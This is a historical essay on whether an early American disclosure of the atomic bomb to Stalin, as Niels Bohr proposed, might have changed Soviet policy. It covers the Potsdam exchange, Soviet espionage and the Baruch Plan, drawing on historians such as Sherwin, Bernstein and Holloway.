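The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, recommended that Truman tell the Russians about it if a suitable opportunity arose. Truman would say that the Americans were working on the weapon, that it had every prospect of success, and that they expected to use it against Japan. According to Gordin, in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, Truman and Churchill both resisted until they heard that the test had succeeded. Churchill then changed his mind because he thought the news might help in the negotiations, which was very different from Bohr's reason for telling Stalin.

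At about 7:30 p.m. on 24 July, as a session broke up, Truman walked over to Stalin. He left his interpreter, Charles Bohlen, behind so that the conversation would look casual, and Stalin's interpreter, V. N. Pavlov, translated. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the exchange states that nobody has found an official record. Historians have only later accounts, several of them given many years afterwards.

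| Witness | Where he was | What he recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Truman | Talking to Stalin | He mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force"; Stalin was glad and hoped for "good use" of it against the Japanese |
| Pavlov | Interpreting | Stalin said nothing and nodded |
| Churchill | About five yards away | Stalin seemed delighted; Truman told him afterwards that Stalin had not asked a question |
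| Anthony Eden, British foreign secretary | Nearby | Stalin said only "Thank you" |
| Bohlen | Across the room | Stalin was so offhand that Bohlen wondered whether he had understood |
| James Byrnes, US secretary of state | Heard about it from Truman straight afterwards | Truman described a new bomb and said he would use it soon unless Japan surrendered; Stalin hoped he would |
| Molotov | Beside Stalin, by his own account | Truman wanted to shock them and did not say "atomic", but they understood at once |
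| Marshal Georgii Zhukov | Not on the attendance list for the session | Truman was attempting "political blackmail"; Stalin gave nothing away |

The witnesses agree that Truman was brief and that Stalin stayed calm. None of them reports that Truman called the weapon atomic. They disagree about Stalin's answer, and Pavlov, who had to translate it, remembered no words at all. Truman and Byrnes also differ over whether Truman announced a plan to use the bomb on Japan or Stalin brought up Japan himself.

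The Soviet accounts need the most care. The attendance list in *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)* puts Molotov at the session, but Gordin doubts that he was standing with Stalin and Truman when they spoke, since nobody else noticed him there. He probably heard about the conversation from Stalin immediately afterwards. Zhukov is not on the list, so he too may have been repeating what he heard that evening. Both men told their stories long after the Cold War had begun, when talk of American blackmail was standard in Moscow.

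Truman took Stalin's calm at Potsdam for ignorance of the bomb. As late as 1959 he insisted that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon". Soviet archives prove him wrong, because they show that Stalin had signed orders for his own atomic project. Stalin's calm is not evidence of what he knew, since he might have looked just as calm if he had understood nothing. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Molotov told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman noticed "something like a smirk" and concluded that the bomb had not been a secret at all.

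Truman did not make Bohr's proposal at Potsdam, although some readers have taken Stalin's coolness there as a sign of how he would have received it. Truman did not mention control or suggest further talks, so Stalin had nothing to accept or refuse. He also spoke eight days after a successful test, with the weapon ready for use. Bohr had warned in March that an offer made so late would look like coercion. If Zhukov and Molotov reported the Soviet reaction honestly, even a remark that offered nothing looked coercive. Stalin might have listened differently in the summer of 1944, when there was no finished bomb, but he might equally have nodded and said nothing.

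### From Potsdam to the first Soviet test

Zhukov recalled that Stalin told Molotov that evening they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. Molotov and Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, left similar accounts. Gordin concludes that Truman's remark appears to have accelerated the Soviet bomb. Holloway is more doubtful about how much changed at Potsdam. Stalin badly wanted to enter the war against Japan before it ended, because Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him territory at Yalta for joining. If he had grasped that the new weapon might end the war within weeks, he would probably have hurried his attack. But he left the date at 10 August until the bomb fell on Hiroshima on the 6th, and then moved it forward by forty-eight hours.

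Hiroshima did change the project. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree setting up a Special Committee under Beria, with power to give orders to the rest of the government. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, though the country had lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them finding and mining uranium in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

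Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with plutonium production delayed the test until 29 August 1949, in Kazakhstan. The bomb followed the American plutonium design that Fuchs had described. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The best estimates Holloway found suggest that Soviet scientists would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb.

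## Would an early approach have changed Soviet policy?

Martin Sherwin made the best-known case that an early approach might have changed Soviet policy. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), he borrowed Robert Frost's phrase "the road not taken" for the wartime approach to Stalin that never happened. According to a review in The New York Review of Books on 19 February 1976, he argued that the Americans needed to give their ally only a general idea of the project during the war, so that post-war control could become "a realistic option". They did not need to hand over scientific secrets, which Soviet spies were collecting anyway. This is a fairly modest claim, since it allows that post-war control could still have failed.

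The reviewer admired Sherwin's research but objected that in this part of the book he never considered what sort of man Stalin was. If Stalin was "only a few degrees less loathsome than Hitler", the reviewer asked, what could trust between allies have meant? The reviewer also thought Sherwin's alternative ignored the diplomatic realities Sherwin himself had established, and amounted to little more than a "retrospective pious hope".

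The objection about diplomatic realities mostly concerns Washington and London. Sherwin argues that Roosevelt did not intend to tell Stalin, but Stalin might have responded differently to a president who did. The objection about Stalin's character matters more here. Bohr's plan included inspection, so the West would not have had to rely on Stalin's word, but Stalin would have had to let foreigners into Soviet factories. According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Stimson recognised this difficulty at Potsdam and wrote to Truman that no control organisation could work if it had to rely on an autocratic state with a secret police. By September he was still urging a direct approach to Moscow.

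The same review covered the memoirs of Averell Harriman, the wartime ambassador in Moscow. Harriman thought that Soviet leaders took generosity for weakness and did not expect something for nothing, and that the Americans should have bargained hard over Eastern Europe while the Soviet Union still desperately needed their aid. By that reasoning, it would have been better to discuss the bomb in 1944 than in 1946, provided the Americans asked for something in return. Bohr's plan met that condition, since each government would have had to say what it would concede.

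### Bernstein, Gowing and Oppenheimer

Barton Bernstein's 1975 article is less sceptical than his usual reputation as Sherwin's opponent suggests. Bernstein wrote that American secrecy, and the failure to invite the Soviet Union to join in post-war control, "undoubtedly contributed to the Cold War". He called the wartime policy one of several "missed opportunities" to reach limited agreements and to test whether the two countries could cooperate on something vital. His account differs from a simple story of a lost chance mainly in treating the policy as one of several causes of the Cold War.

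Near the end of the article, Bernstein also wrote that American restraint "would not have prevented the breakdown" of the alliance. He was imagining a United States that had no bomb after Japan's surrender and therefore demanded less, not a Roosevelt who had told Stalin about the bomb in 1944, so the remark is not a direct judgment on Bohr's plan. It is still a reason to doubt that the plan would have achieved much, because it implies that other quarrels, especially over Eastern Europe, were enough to break the alliance. Even so, Bernstein thought that without the bomb there might have been "an uneasy truce, with less fear and antagonism".

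Margaret Gowing is also hard to class as a sceptic. Later writers often report her as holding that telling the Russians might have made no difference, but that keeping silent doomed the control talks after the war. Anyone who holds both views agrees with Sherwin about the harm silence did, but is less confident that telling the Russians would have helped.

Oppenheimer was gloomier about Stalin than any of them. He wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that early action would have changed the course of history. But he thought acting on Bohr's advice would have been good for the West. At the least, it might have freed Americans of a "rather blasphemous sense of omnipotence" and of their delusions about secrecy. General Groves, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

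Some later verdicts concern a different proposal from Bohr's. Shepherd (2014), reviewing Graham Farmelo's book on Churchill and the bomb, called the idea that Bohr could have prevented an arms race "chimeric". But he described Bohr's plan as sharing atomic secrets with the Soviets, which would have given them much more than Bohr proposed. The arms control expert Daryl Kimball (2023), in *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now*, blames American leaders for seeking short-term advantage over the Soviet Union. He quotes Oppenheimer's 1965 remark that talks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should have begun "the day after Trinity", the first test. Bohr's opportunity had passed by then, because he wanted talks before the bomb was finished.

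### What the spies do to the argument

Stalin's spies had told him about the project before Bohr met Churchill or Roosevelt. A sceptic can therefore say that disclosure would have told Stalin nothing new and so given him no reason to change his policy. Sherwin's supporters can reply that the secrecy protected nothing and showed Stalin that his allies were hiding something from him.

The sceptical argument does not account for the most important part of Bohr's proposal, the offer to negotiate. Spies could tell Stalin that the Americans were building a bomb, but not that they were willing to put it under joint rules, because the Americans had not decided to do so.

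Disclosure would also have risked speeding up the Soviet bomb project. In 1944 the project was tiny, and Beria still distrusted the spies' reports. If Roosevelt had privately told Stalin about the bomb, that would have been good evidence that the reports were true. If the talks had then failed, Stalin might have begun his crash programme a year earlier. The shortage of uranium would have slowed him, but he could at least have started a serious search for it. Bohr would have had to argue that the chance of agreement was worth this risk.

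The argument that silence caused distrust also has problems. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko support a version of it in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). According to a 2011 review by Yana Skorobogatov, they trace the first signs of the split with Moscow to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret. But Soviet agents had been collecting British atomic secrets since 1941, so the spying cannot have been a response to that agreement. Harriman guessed that Stalin was calm about Truman's behaviour over the bomb because he would have done the same in Truman's place.

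Soviet leaders resented the bomb by the autumn of 1945, but the diplomats whose reports Bernstein collected attributed this to American power. Clark Kerr, the British ambassador in Moscow, wrote that the Soviets reacted with "spleen" when the bomb seemed to become an instrument of American policy. Harriman reported in November that the bomb had offset the strength of the Red Army and must have revived an old feeling of insecurity. In these reports, neither man blamed the wartime silence. The silence may have added to Soviet suspicion, but there is little evidence that it did much harm by itself.

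A little evidence also bears on Churchill's fear that Stalin would respond to disclosure by asking to send an expert. Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945 to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Oppenheimer's essay describes him as "touchingly afraid" that the Russians would ask him how to make a bomb, when they were less eager to discuss the subject than he was. By then, though, they had Fuchs's description and the published American history of the project, so they had less reason to ask than they would have had in 1944.

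### The Baruch Plan as evidence

The United States eventually offered international control, and the Soviet Union turned it down. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, named after the two American officials who oversaw the work. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant, and the United States would hand over its bombs at the end. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. The original draft left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

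Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries begin by banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones within three months. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

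Stalin's rejection of the 1946 Baruch Plan is a weak test of Bohr's idea, because he had good reasons to refuse that particular plan, and a much less suspicious leader might have done the same. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that it called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the Americans could go on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress. The Americans were asking for information on both before deciding whether to commit themselves. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the Americans to control any international control organisation in practice.

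But better terms would probably not have been enough. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, The New York Review of Books reported that Stalin would have rejected the plan even if it had kept the veto. He suspected that control was a way of making the American monopoly permanent.

Stalin's own cables, which Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, support this reading, including one that looks like a concession. On 7 November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it left out control. He suggested calling for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. Holloway warns that this does not mean either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had been running a crash programme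 for more than a year, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. He was willing to endorse inspection in public when opposing it embarrassed him, but this does not show that he would have admitted inspectors.

The 1946 talks also took place in conditions that Bohr had hoped to avoid. By then the Americans had used two bombs and had more. In September 1945, at the London conference of foreign ministers, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes answered that if Molotov did not stop stalling he would pull one out of his hip pocket "and let you have it". Byrnes was joking and Molotov laughed, but Byrnes had told colleagues that he hoped the bomb would strengthen his negotiating position at the conference.

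Other scientists foresaw the same trouble as Bohr. In June 1945 the Franck Committee, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They wrote that it would be very difficult to persuade the world to trust a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret and then suddenly released it. American policymakers expected the opposite, that using the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. It did not do so on atomic control, though Bernstein thinks it may have helped in a small way elsewhere, by contributing to the postponement of an election in Bulgaria in August 1945.

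American support for international control was also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Bernstein wrote in "The Quest for Security" (1974) that even the scientists gave "far more energy and thought" in 1946 to winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than to analysing the American plans for international control.

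In the summer of 1944 nobody had a bomb to give up, and the Soviet project was too small for anyone in Moscow to have much at stake in it. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence of whether Stalin would have agreed to talks then, but better evidence of whether he would have accepted the inspection that had to follow. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any scheme thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have let in so many foreigners that Stalin would have seen it as a threat to his state. Inspectors might also have shown an enemy where to attack. An earlier start would have made this problem less urgent, but the Soviet Union would have been just as closed.

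Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI to draw lessons for controlling powerful new technologies. They call the failure of the 1945–46 talks "overdetermined" and think only very different circumstances could have prevented it, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or equal military power on both sides. But those talks took place after the bomb existed. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise Bohr's proposal but do not include an earlier approach to Stalin in their list of alternatives. The situation in 1944 partly met their condition of equal power, because neither country had an atomic weapon. Their pessimism about agreements between rivals therefore does not settle whether Bohr's timing would have helped.

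### Would Stalin have given up a bomb of his own?

Looking back forty years later, in a passage that Holloway quotes, Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up building an atomic bomb. He added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. This second remark makes the first weaker evidence about 1944, because it suggests that Stalin's refusal depended partly on American behaviour. But to change that behaviour, an American president would have had to surrender a monopoly he was about to acquire, and Roosevelt would not even admit to Stalin that the project existed.

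Holloway's account of why Stalin wanted the bomb gives Bohr's proposal some support. In 1945 Stalin did not expect a war soon, but he feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to impose a post-war settlement on him. An agreement that ended the monopoly would have removed this fear, and an offer made before the bomb was ready would have looked less like a way of preserving the monopoly.

Stalin also had longer-term reasons for wanting the bomb, which did not depend on what the Americans did. In July 1945 he told the Chinese statesman T. V. Soong that Germany and Japan would rise again, as Germany had within fifteen to twenty years of the Treaty of Versailles. In February 1946 he said that the country needed at least three more five-year plans to be ready for "all contingencies". Holloway concludes that Stalin expected another world war. A ruler preparing for one would want the most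 powerful weapon available unless he believed that international control would still be working twenty years later, and it is hard to imagine Stalin believing that.

Holloway doubted that Soviet policy would have changed if the Americans had told Stalin about the bomb before Hiroshima, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to a notice of Holloway's book in Amok Dispatch. The notice is a brief summary, but it fits what Holloway has written about the 1946 talks.

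Craig and Radchenko reach a similar conclusion, but their argument depends less on Stalin. As Skorobogatov explains it, real control required an international body that could seize both countries' bombs, monitor their work and intervene in their internal affairs, and neither government would have given up so much sovereignty. According to a review in Times Higher Education, neither could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. Open Road Media's summary of their book says that the dangers of the bomb meant halfway measures "would protect no one".

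If that argument is right, Bohr's plan would have failed at any date, because a state that could not tolerate a 1 per cent risk in 1946 could hardly have tolerated it in 1944. But the argument is stronger against preventing the arms race than against limiting it. The Times Higher Education reviewer noted that arms control had come a long way since 1946, and suggested that it had been too early then. The two countries did later sign treaties that capped their weapons without creating a world government. By then each had so many weapons that a little cheating would not have left the other defenceless, whereas in the 1940s a handful of hidden bombs could have mattered a great deal.

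An early approach might still have slowed the race by making Stalin less anxious to catch up. But he ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, when he saw what the bomb could do. Friendly talks in 1944 would probably not have changed that order much unless they had produced an agreement by August 1945, or at least persuaded the Americans to consult him before using the bomb. According to the Amok Dispatch notice, Holloway also doubted that Stalin would have held back from the hydrogen bomb if the Americans had done so first.
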